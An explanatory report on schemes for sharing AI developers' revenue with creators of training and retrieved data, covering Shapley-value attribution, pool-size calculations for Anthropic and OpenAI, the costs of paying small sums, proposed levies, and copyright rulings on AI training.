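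Unlike MaxShapley, the method works with any measure of usefulness, including user ratings and reading time. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested it on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions per product and the eight most relevant reviews for each question. It needed significantly fewer evaluations than random sampling or KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

They also measured how far simpler rules depart from the exact Shapley value. Splitting the money equally among the eight reviews gave an average error of more than 150%, and weighting them by relevance to the question gave more than 30%. These errors are a serious objection to paying by citation, but they are averages of percentage errors, which can be enormous for documents with almost no value. If a review deserves 1% and an equal split gives it 12.5%, the error is 1,150%, even though little money goes to the wrong person. The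 30% figure for relevance weights is more informative, and a company might accept that error in return for a rule that costs almost nothing to run.

The company would put a set share of the revenue from each question into a pool and divide it among the retrieved documents according to their Shapley values. For subscriptions, it would score only a random sample of questions, as the Shapley Royalty Share does for training data. Sampling addresses the objection about tenth-of-a-cent payments, because the company can score a small fraction of its answers and still estimate a large publisher's share well. However, the sample would probably miss a small site that appears in one answer in a million.

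Ye and Yoganarasimhan think publishers would find it hard to game such a system, partly because search companies keep their retrieval methods secret. But publishers in Google's pilot complain about the same secrecy, and a company that published its formula would help both honest publishers and cheats.

### A proposal to pay for influence on every output

Some researchers want per-answer payments to cover training data as well as retrieved documents. Gengrui Zhang argued at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, that developers should pay data providers in proportion to their data's measurable effect on each output (*GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*). In Zhang's example, a provider whose data has a 20% influence on an answer that brings in $10 receives $2.

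The example merges the two divisions of money. If 20% is the provider's weight among all creators, paying it $2 gives the creators the whole $10 and leaves the developer nothing. With a pool share of 10%, the provider would get 20 cents. If 20% is instead the provider's share of everything that produced the answer, including the developer's computing and engineering, $2 is the right payment. But ordinary data attribution can't supply that number, because it compares training texts only with one another. The calculation would have to include the developer as a player.

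In its abstract, *Position: Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems* contrasts this approach with one-time licences and blanket agreements, which it criticises as too coarse. The objection has some force, because under News Corp's fixed fee, OpenAI pays the same whether its customers rely on the *Wall Street Journal* every day or hardly ever. A fixed fee also can't grow if the product unexpectedly earns ten times as much. But it protects the publisher if the product fails, and small creators who need money now may prefer a fixed fee.

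Zhang presents the proposal as a research programme and acknowledges what it lacks. Developers would need faster estimates of which training examples most influenced an output, and the estimates would have to work across pretraining, later training and distillation. An auditor would need a way to verify the payments. Zhang suggests contracts that the developer manages alone, shared databases that creators can audit, or a network in which all parties keep the records together. Shared records could prove that a provider received $2 for a score of 20%, but not that the score was correct, which is harder to prove.

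### What the deals suggest about demand

So far, few buyers or sellers seem willing to pay for precise weights. Anthropic's settlement pays the same for a bestseller as for an obscure monograph, yet owners claimed 91.3% of the listed works, and those who opted out held only 1,802 (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). The alternative for most authors was an expensive lawsuit of their own, so these figures are weak evidence that they thought equal payments were fair. The settlement does show that a simple rule can get money to the owners of hundreds of thousands of works without measuring what each work contributed.

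For retrieval, the computation required is no longer a good reason not to measure each source's contribution. MaxShapley needs little enough to run on a sample of answers, and Patel and colleagues have released the code. Companies still mostly sell access by the page, citation or year. Large publishers have little reason to change this, since those with a well-known name can negotiate more than a formula would pay them. Some sellers want something other than money for each use. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request a quote from a plumber, and the value of that button depends little on how much Yelp's text shaped the answer.

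The terms of most deals are secret, and those that are public come mainly from large companies and court cases. A developer may have tested a model with and without a publisher's archive before agreeing to a fixed fee, in which case the fee already reflects an estimate of the archive's marginal contribution. Or it may have paid to avoid a lawsuit, in which case the fee reflects legal risk. An outsider who sees only a total, such as "$250 million over five years", can't tell which.

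Creators have not had a real chance to choose Shapley weights either. Google could let the sites in its pilot choose between its present method and a published Shapley formula for dividing the same pool, and show each site what it would earn under both. If small sites chose the formula even when it paid them slightly less, that would be good evidence that they value being able to check the calculation.

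## Calculations of what each creator would receive

No frontier developer shares its revenue with all the creators of its training data, but the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI allow a rough calculation of what creators would receive if these companies did. The revenue figures come from a stock market filing and press reports, and the numbers of works and creators are assumptions.

### Revenue and the size of the pool

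Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35.3 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based partly on the filing, gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and its 2025 figures imply another $2.0 billion for the last quarter of 2025.

OpenAI's accounts aren't public. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) reports $5.7 billion for the first quarter, up 35.7% from the previous quarter, which implies $4.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025. The total for the four quarters is about $26.6 billion.

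| Pool share β | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 30% | $10.6 billion | $8.0 billion | $18.6 billion |
| 55% | $19.4 billion | $14.6 billion | $34.0 billion |

The 10% share is close to the Shapley result for a model that barely needs half its data. GEMA proposed 30% of net income for music, and YouTube pays creators 55% of revenue from ads on long videos. Anthropic could hardly afford YouTube's rate at present. It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 57% of its revenue, so adding a 55% pool would have brought its costs to more than its revenue.

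The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through cloud providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. A pool of 10% of that revenue would then shrink by $210 million to $350 million, even though customers paid the same amount.

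The choice of year affects the payments more. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, which brings the two companies' combined revenue for that year to only $17.7 billion. But Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion. If both companies held that pace for a year, every payment below would roughly double.

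### Equal payments per work

If both developers trained on the same 15 trillion tokens and the average text is 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the training data contains 15 billion texts. If every text also has an owner who can claim a share, dividing the combined pool equally would pay 41 cents per text a year at a β of 10%, $1.24 at 30% and $2.27 at 55%.

A novel would earn the same 41 cents as a product review. Paying by length instead would give a 100,000-word book $55 a year at 10%, $165 at 30% and about $300 at 55%. An 800-word news article would earn 44 cents, $1.32 or $2.42 at the same percentages.

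These rates are far below what large publishers have negotiated. OpenAI's share of the 10% pool would pay about 19 cents per article, so News Corp would need about 264 million articles to match the $50 million a year it gets from its OpenAI licence. Either its archive is worth much more than its length suggests, or OpenAI is also paying for other things, such as current news and protection from a lawsuit.

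### Equal and skewed payments per creator

The number of creators is even less certain than the number of works. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says billions of internet users produced content that went into training data. The table uses 2 billion creators for a pool that pays everyone, 10 million for one limited mostly to professionals, and 100 million for something in between. Publishers that own rights count as creators here.

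The skewed division assumes that payments follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest recipient gets half as much as the largest, the third-largest gets a third as much, and so on. The median is the payment to the recipient in the middle of the ranking, and the tenth-largest recipient represents a large publisher.

| Creators | Payment a year | β = 10% | β = 30% | β = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
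| 10 million | Equal | $620 | $1,860 | $3,400 |
| | Skewed: median | $74 | $220 | $410 |
| | Skewed: large publisher | $37 million | $111 million | $204 million |
| 100 million | Equal | $62 | $186 | $340 |
| | Skewed: median | $6.50 | $20 | $36 |
| | Skewed: large publisher | $33 million | $98 million | $179 million |
| 2 billion | Equal | $3.10 | $9.30 | $17 |
| | Skewed: median | $0.28 | $0.84 | $1.55 |
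| | Skewed: large publisher | $28 million | $84 million | $155 million |

The median creator receives about a tenth of what an equal split would pay. Admitting more creators greatly reduces the median creator's payment but only slightly reduces the large publisher's, because the newcomers join at the bottom of the ranking, where payments are tiny.

Nobody knows whether contribution weights would follow Zipf's law. With 100 million creators, Zipf's law would give the top ten 15% of the pool, whereas the top ten artists received 9.3% in the French study of Spotify and Deezer. If payments fell with the square root of the rank instead, the median at a β of 10% would rise from $6.50 to $44, and the large publisher's payment would drop from $33 million to about $98,000. The publisher's payment therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed skew. The median stays below $62 in both cases, so better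 weights alone would not give the typical creator a meaningful income from a pool shared by so many people.

### Profit or metered use as the base

If the pool were a share of profit, most creators would currently get nothing. According to Dina, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year, although it made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. If Anthropic's pool paid out quarterly and ignored losses in other quarters, it would have had $97 million to distribute for the second quarter at a β of 10%.

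The amount also depends heavily on how profit is defined. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports a profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted margin of 15% for the third quarter, or about $2.5 billion in profit. Ten per cent of the nine-month total is roughly $420 million, one eighth of what 10% of revenue would bring.

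A pool could also cover only revenue from access to the models. If that means charges for metered use, the pool would cover 79% of Anthropic's revenue but at most about 40% of OpenAI's, since consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to 张. Applying these percentages to the full twelve months reduces the base from $61.9 billion to $38.5 billion. The median payment among 100 million creators at a β of 10% would fall from $6.50 to about $4.

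If subscriptions also count as model access, Anthropic's base hardly changes, since the company earns its money from metered use and subscriptions and sells no ads, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Leaving subscriptions out would give developers a reason to sell more of them.

### What it would cost to write the training data again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write a model's training text from scratch. It assumes a wage of $3.85 an hour and a speed of 30 words a minute. On those assumptions, writing the datasets of 64 language models released from 2016 to 2024 would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

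At their rates, a thousand words cost $2.14 to write. The 15 trillion tokens assumed above are about 11 trillion words, so writing them would cost $24 billion, or 39% of a year's revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. At $30 an hour, it would cost $188 billion, or about three years' revenue.

The low wage and fast writing speed make the estimate conservative. It allows 56 hours for a 100,000-word book and prices the work at $214, with no time for research or second drafts. However, the method also prices every word as if a developer would need to replace it. Much of the web is repetitive, and a developer that lost all its training data would probably not pay people to rewrite every report of the same football match.

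A text's replacement cost reflects the labour of writing it and can differ greatly from its marginal contribution, which is its effect on the model. In the earlier example, A and B hold identical medical texts. If each collection has 100 million words, writing either one would cost about $214,000, yet removing one would not change the model. Conversely, a one-page table of drug interactions might take an afternoon to compile and prevent thousands of wrong answers.

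Replacement cost limits the market price of a text that other people could write, however much the text adds to revenue, because a developer has no reason to pay more than it would cost to commission a substitute. If the table of drug interactions adds $1 million to revenue but a pharmacist could write another for $500, its owner would struggle to get more than $500. Replacement cost is less relevant to a diary from 1916 or the archive of a dead language, which nobody can write again.

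Developers commission new text for post-training, often from experts. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which sells such data, expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million the year before. ddkang estimates that high-quality data for this stage costs more than the computing needed to train on it. But the people who write this text already receive a fee, so their pay is little help in estimating what developers owe to those whose work they copied from the web.

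### The cost of paying small sums

A pool has to find out who wrote what before it can pay anyone, and Kandpal and Raffel point out that training datasets often lack information about authorship. Sending the payments also costs money. *Behind the Curtain* quotes a speech in which President Trump objected that paying for each use would require thousands of contract negotiations. A pool with standard terms avoids those negotiations, but it still has to identify creators and send them money.

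Suppose that checking a person's identity and works costs $5 once, and each annual payment costs $1 to send. With 100 million creators, these costs would total $600 million in the first year. That is a tolerable share, about 10%, of the $6.2 billion pool at a β of 10%, but it comes to $6 per person, nearly all of the median payment of $6.50. With 2 billion creators, the first-year cost would be $12 billion, almost twice the pool.

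These costs are assumptions, and the $5 may be too low. In the authors' settlement with Anthropic, lawyers and administration cost about $277 per claimed book. A routine scheme would avoid most of a lawsuit's costs, but the settlement was easier to administer in one respect, because it covered a finite list of published books.

Collecting societies usually deduct a percentage of what they distribute, so the deduction from a small payment can be less than the cost of sending it. If a society kept 15%, it would deduct 98 cents from the median payment, which costs $1 to send. Deductions from large rightsholders' payments would have to cover the difference.

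Platforms often avoid the problem by holding back money until an account reaches a minimum. With a minimum of $50, a β of 10% and 100 million creators, only about 6.5 million would be paid in the first year. The others would together be owed about $890 million, or 14% of the pool. The median creator would wait eight years for a first payment if revenue stayed the same. Many people would die, change banks or forget the account before then, so the rules would need to specify who gets the unclaimed money. If the developer keeps it, a high minimum would in effect lower β.

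### Why errors hurt small owners most

Errors in contribution estimates also weigh most heavily on small owners. Suppose that a method's error on a single text is typically r times the text's true value, and that errors on different texts are independent. For an owner with n equally valuable texts, some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel:

typical error as a fraction of the owner's true value = r / √n

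If r is 10, the error is 1,000% for an owner with one text, 10% for an owner with 10,000 texts, and 1% for an owner with a million. A large newspaper could accept its payment as roughly right, but a blogger with a single essay would receive an amount determined mostly by chance.

Replacing negative scores with zero makes this worse. Suppose a publisher owns a million texts, a million other people own one text each, and every text is equally valuable, so the publisher should get half the pool. If the errors follow a bell curve with r at 10, about 46% of the single-text owners get a negative score and are paid nothing. Because the scheme raises scores that fall below zero but leaves those that are too high, a single-text owner's score averages 4.5 times its true value. The publisher's errors cancel out across its million texts before the scheme is applied, so its score isn't inflated and its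 share falls from 50% to 18%. It could recover the difference by registering each text under a separate company.

The formula underestimates the error for large owners if a method makes the same mistake on all their texts, because such mistakes don't cancel out. Kandpal and Raffel think valuation methods are not yet reliable enough to determine pay.

### Paying groups

The developer could instead calculate weights for groups of creators, such as a publisher's authors, the members of a collecting society, or everyone who writes about medicine. Grouping 10,000 creators who each own one text would reduce the typical error from 1,000% to 10% under the same assumptions. If 100 million creators were grouped this way, the developer would need weights for 10,000 groups and could send one payment to each.

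The groups would still have to pass the money on to individual creators. A collecting society that already pays its members could add $6.50 to a songwriter's yearly royalties at almost no extra cost. People who post on forums usually don't belong to such a society. A website could collect on their behalf, but it might keep the money, so the pool would need rules on how much reaches the people who wrote the posts. If paying individuals still costs too much, a group could spend its share on grants or libraries, which would support creative work but would no longer pay individuals for their data.

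Grouping also changes the weights, because owners of interchangeable texts get less in total when the calculation treats them as a single contributor. Medical bloggers might therefore earn more in their own group than in one with medical publishers, and people would argue about how to define the groups.

The simplest rule for dividing money within a group is an equal split. If 10,000 writers share $65,000, each receives $6.50. Someone whose manual accounts for a tenth of the group's contribution would also receive $6.50, instead of the $6,500 due under exact weights. The group could reduce such errors by using records it already has, such as sales, library loans or citations, to at least distinguish a widely used manual from an abandoned blog.

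## Official studies, legal proposals and simpler alternatives

In 2024, France's culture minister asked the CSPLA, a council that advises on copyright, to study how AI companies should pay for cultural works. Farchy and Blain (2025) cover the economics in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*. They split the problem into three steps: choosing which revenue counts, setting creators' share of it (the pool share), and dividing that share among works (the contribution weights).

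### Measured contribution in the French study

Farchy and Blain consider a Shapley-type method ideal in theory but too expensive to run at scale. For general-purpose models, they conclude that neither retraining nor similarity scores would work in practice. One catalogue of books or songs makes so little difference to such a model that measuring the difference could cost more than the catalogue earns. They see more promise in specialised models trained on a few known catalogues, and the most in the last step, dividing an agreed sum among the works in one cultural sector.

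The argument from cost has weakened since it was made in June 2025, and the accuracy of the scores is now the better objection. A single training run can score every catalogue, so all the owners would share the cost.

With ProMark, the developer adds an invisible mark to each group of pictures before training, and the trained model reproduces traces of those marks in its output. A mark in a generated picture is evidence that the model drew on the group that carried it. However, the method can't help with existing models, and it works only if people can't get round the marks.

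Farchy and Blain would set creators' share of revenue according to what the AI product is for. General-purpose models would pay the lowest rate. Specialised cultural tools would pay a middle rate, or the highest rate if their output competes with human works. French music licensing already works this way. A hairdresser who plays background music pays a much smaller percentage of revenue than a nightclub. But general chatbots, which have the most revenue, would pay the lowest rate even though they can also write songs and draw illustrations. The maker of an illustration tool might therefore cut its bill by adding a chatbot.

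The study also describes an attempt to calculate such a share from customers' behaviour. The economist Ernst Fehr's consulting firm estimated what Google should pay Swiss publishers for press content in its search results. It started with 1 billion Swiss francs of revenue and counted the 55% linked to news. It then took 70% of that, because an experiment suggested that this proportion of people wouldn't have used the search engine without the press content. Finally, it gave publishers 40% of the result:

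1 billion × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 154 million francs

That is a pool share of about 15%. An AI developer could run a similar experiment by offering some customers a model trained without newspapers, to measure how they react to the loss, which test scores don't measure. This would take one extra model instead of thousands. But the 40% would still be a judgement about bargaining, and Farchy and Blain consider the Swiss figures open to dispute.

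### The European Parliament's economic study

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), written for the European Parliament, compares legal regimes by their total benefit to users, developers and creators. Peukert argues that the purpose of payment should be to keep new work coming, since paying for existing works doesn't create more of them.

In the model, the value of AI to its users is

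A = σ^γ × D × μ^m, with μ = min[ new works / (λ × D), 1 ]

D is the stock of existing works, σ is the fraction of it that developers may use, and λ is the fraction that goes stale each period. The exponents γ and m determine how much value the AI loses when part of the stock is unavailable or new work runs short. If the stock is 100 and 10% goes stale each year, 10 new works a year keep the AI fully up to date. With only 8, μ is 0.8, and the AI loses 20% of its value if m is 1.

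Creators receive a royalty, which is a percentage of AI revenue. It pays for new work but also raises prices, so the best royalty is roughly the lowest one that replaces what goes stale. Peukert puts numbers on the model as an illustration and warns that they aren't policy advice:

| Regime | Total benefit a year | Creators' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence: developers may use every work at a rate set by an authority | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
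| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Free use, with no right to opt out | $79.8 billion | No royalty |
| Free use, unless the creator opts out | $73.9 billion | No royalty |

The statutory licence ranks first because developers can use all the data and creators keep producing new work. The opt-out ranks last because some creators withdraw their works and nobody pays for new ones.

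Under the regime that performs best in the model, creators gain almost nothing, by design, because they receive about $2.2 billion in royalties and spend about the same producing the extra work. Developers keep $2.3 billion, so total sales are $4.5 billion and the royalty that Peukert calls "modest" is about 49% of revenue. The assumed sales are tiny by current standards, and $2.2 billion would be less than 4% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earned in the year to September 2026. The model is therefore more useful as an argument for funding new work than as a guide to what share of revenue should go into the pool.

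The argument also depends on creators producing less when nobody pays them. Peukert cites four studies of picture platforms, all of which found effects of about 20%. One found that uploads to Unsplash fell by about a fifth after the platform released images for commercial AI training. The studies can't show whether money was the reason, and novelists may react differently from photographers.

One objection to a statutory licence is that creators lose the power to negotiate. Peukert replies that giving rightsholders all the bargaining power would reduce the total benefit by about $35 billion, mostly at consumers' expense. But this total values a dollar equally whoever receives it, so people who think creators have earned part of the revenue won't be persuaded.

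*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) defends the opt-out that Peukert ranks last. Biga, whose research Meta funded, argues that an opt-out gives developers broad access while letting owners keep control, and that copyright still protects owners when a model's output copies their work. That protection doesn't help an illustrator who loses commissions to AI images that don't copy any particular artist.

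### Four schemes that don't measure each work

Open Future, a European policy organisation, and Mistral, a French AI developer, have each proposed a levy, which is a compulsory payment that a collective body would distribute. An Indian government department has proposed a compulsory licence, and the economist Joshua Gans has proposed compensating creators for lost profits.

| Proposal | Trigger | Base | Who receives the money |
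|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Selling access in the EU to a model trained on public content | EU revenue from model access | Creators and rightsholders, with a fixed part for libraries, open knowledge projects and public media |
| Mistral | Marketing or operating an AI model commercially in Europe | Revenue, at 1% to 1.5% | A European fund for new content and the cultural sector |
| India | Earning money from a model trained on copyrighted works | Global revenue | Registered creators, through collecting societies |
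| Gans | A creator's loss above a threshold | The creator's lost profit | The creator who proves the loss |

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes ending rightsholders' current right under EU law to opt publicly available works out of AI training. The main objection is that creators would lose the right to refuse. Open Future replies that they could still put their work behind a paywall, which would keep it out of the scheme and let them license it. This suits a newspaper with subscribers better than an illustrator who has to show pictures publicly to find clients. The proposal does not set the percentage each group of recipients would get.

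Losing the right to refuse is also a legal problem. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions only in certain special cases. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a licence for virtually every work may be too broad to qualify. Open Future's version is narrower because it leaves out paywalled works, but it would still cover most of the open web.

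A voluntary levy would avoid that problem but might raise little money, because the large commercial developers, which have most of the revenue, would not join. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses a project that uses only licensed works and has in effect created a levy by contract.

Mistral's levy would apply to American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, considers the present legal protections patchy and overly complex. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* likens the deal to a compulsory purchase order, because creators could neither negotiate the price nor refuse. Mensch responds that the levy wouldn't replace licensing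 agreements, but developers would have little reason to buy licences for material they could already copy without liability. The 1.5% rate is also low. Even if the levy covered all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's worldwide revenue, it would raise about $930 million a year, compared with $6.2 billion at a pool share of 10%.

India's industry department recommended its scheme in a December 2025 working paper, not a bill. A proposed body called CRCAT would collect a mandatory fee and pass the money to existing collecting societies (Matthan, *AI use of original work*, 2025). Creators couldn't opt out, and some fear that the rates would undervalue their work. As a safeguard, an expert committee would set the rates and courts could review them, according to Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* (2025).

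Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that only registered rightsholders would be paid, with nothing for Wikipedia and other shared sources. A charge on global revenue is also hard to copy elsewhere, because if fifty countries each took 2%, a developer would owe all of its revenue.

Gans proposes compensating creators for their losses instead of giving them a share of developers' revenue, according to Brinsa's (2026) summary in *Involuntary Credit* of Gans's October 2026 essay, "Permission to Learn". Developers could train on anything without asking. After a model's release, a creator whose loss exceeded a threshold could claim the difference between their actual earnings and what they would have earned if the AI had never existed.

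Suppose an illustrator would have earned $60,000 without AI but now earns $35,000. She could claim $25,000, even if her pictures made no difference to the model and so had a Shapley value of zero. An author whose textbook greatly improved the model would get nothing if the book sold as well as before.

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, finds that when there are too many works to negotiate over, deciding on payment afterwards can produce more social welfare than either full copyright or none. Brinsa objects that Gans assumes everyone can see each creator's loss. In practice, the illustrator would need an expert to separate the AI's effect from that of a recession or a change in fashion. She would also have to show which of several developers' models her clients used instead.

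In an article for the Rotman School of Management, Gans replies that perfect measurement is unlikely, but that it may be possible to identify and compensate the worst cases. He accepts that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are owed. If the expert evidence cost $30,000, the illustrator would lose money by claiming her $25,000. Brinsa also points out that courts could allow training before lawmakers create any right to compensation, which would leave creators unable to stop the training or to claim payment for it.

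### Whether training needs permission

If the law lets developers train on every public work, an owner can't negotiate a pool share by refusing permission, even though the owner's contribution weight stays the same. Any pool would then depend on a statute or on the developer's goodwill. If training needs permission, owners can bargain by withholding their data.

In the United States, the question depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. How a developer obtained its copies still matters. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found Anthropic's use of pirated works infringing, according to *Training on Trial* (2026), and that finding led to the authors' settlement.

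The two judges disagreed about market dilution, a harm that would occur if, for example, an AI model wrote 100,000 romance novels that copied no existing book but reduced sales of human-written ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) reports that the judge in *Kadrey* suggested such competition could count against fair use, while the judge in *Bartz* rejected this. The *Kadrey* comments didn't decide the case, so they don't bind other courts. If higher courts accept the theory, a shared pool may suit the harm better than individual damages, because thousands of novelists would each lose a few sales and none could point to a copied book.

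On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters.

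Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the decision as a warning to developers of generative models. The ruling probably helps copyright owners most when an AI product competes directly for their customers, as Ross did. A chatbot that learned grammar from a novel is a harder case. The ruling also doesn't bind the California courts that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

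EU law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, unless the owner has reserved the right. Peukert notes that lawyers still dispute whether this covers AI training.

Legislators could also create a new right. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training. It would give owners a reason to negotiate and developers a clear rule, but finding and paying millions of owners would be as hard as before.

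### Whether the money reaches creators

A compulsory payment to a rightsholder may not reach the creator. Farchy and Blain report that book authors receive an average of 10% of bookshop revenue. If AI payments followed the same ratio, a novel that earned $1,000 from a pool would bring its author $100, compared with $500 under the default split in the Anthropic settlement. An illustrator who had sold all rights for a flat fee might get nothing.

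Better contribution weights wouldn't settle who should be paid for a novel, because they measure only what the novel added to the model. If the author and publisher counted as separate players and each could withhold the book, the Shapley value would split the novel's share equally between them. But if the publisher alone controlled the rights, the author would get nothing, despite having written the book.

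Open Future proposes a right to payment that creators can't sign away. Collecting societies would have to manage it, and authors and performers would be guaranteed a share that a publisher couldn't take through a clause in its standard contract. But if the guaranteed share were only 10%, authors would be no better off than under the ratio in publishing.

### Lists of works and owners

Running a pool also requires knowing which works the developer used and who owns them. A California bill, A.B. 412, would require developers to identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued against the bill in Techdirt in June 2026. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works for developers to check, and software companies can register code without revealing it.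 The EFF expects the burden of complying to strengthen the largest AI companies.

This is a strong objection to making developers work out who owns every file, but a weaker one to making them record which files they used. A developer could keep web addresses and digital fingerprints (short codes computed from each file), and owners, who know their own works best, could search these records for them. But fingerprints would miss translations and altered copies, and developers would object to revealing how they select data.

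Some owners would never come forward. Peukert cites estimates that about 13% of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. The estimates are as high as 95% for early 20th-century newspapers. Clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the works. Even works with known owners may have many of them. For example, the number of songwriters and publishers per music track has tripled in 60 years.

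The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template asks developers to list their main datasets, and large developers to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content copied. A newspaper may therefore learn that a developer copied its website, but not which articles the developer used or at what stage of training. Farchy and Blain compare such disclosure to listing what is in a cook's cupboard without giving the amount of each ingredient that went into a dish.

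The European Parliament has also backed a central register of opt-outs. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* criticises the Parliament for not explaining how its recommendations would lead to a working payment system. Such a register records who refuses to take part, whereas running a pool mainly requires knowing who should be paid.

### What an auditor would need

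Only the developer can calculate contribution weights, because it alone has the full training data and the records of each training run. To repeat the calculation, an auditor would need the training files, a list of who owns them, the order in which the model was trained on them, the training code and the copies of the model saved during training. The auditor would also need the test used as the utility function and the revenue from each product.

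Checking revenue may matter more than checking the contribution weights, and accountants already audit revenue. Once the pool is a fixed percentage of revenue, changing the weights doesn't save the developer money. The developer could still favour a publisher that threatened to sue, but it has a much stronger reason to understate the revenue that counts towards the pool.

Peukert suggests that regulators check the contribution weights by requiring companies to report how performance changes with different subsets of the data, and that independent researchers run such tests too. An auditor could wait until the developer had finalized its weights, then pick groups of creators at random and retrain a model without each group in turn. If the weights were wrong for 10% of groups, 30 such checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those groups.

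The auditor would find it harder to recognise a wrong weight. Even good attribution methods agree only moderately with the results of retraining, so a mismatch could come from cheating or ordinary error. The auditor could more easily confirm that the developer had run the agreed formula on the recorded data, but that would not show that the formula measured contribution well.

Governments could make market access conditional on such checks. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes that the United Kingdom allow developers to train and sell models only if they pay a levy and meet auditable transparency rules.

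Farchy and Blain's worked example of the Shapley value contains arithmetic errors. It has three owners, A, B and C, whose data has a utility of 50, 40 and 30 when used alone. A with B scores 80, A with C scores 80, B with C scores 60, and all three together score 100. The study gives A 42.5% of the money, B 32.5% and C 25%, but the correct shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. In one place, the study counts A's addition to B as 30 instead of 40, and in another it enters 30 for B where its own list has 20. Readers can find these mistakes only because the study prints the utility of every coalition, since the incorrect percentages also add up to 100.
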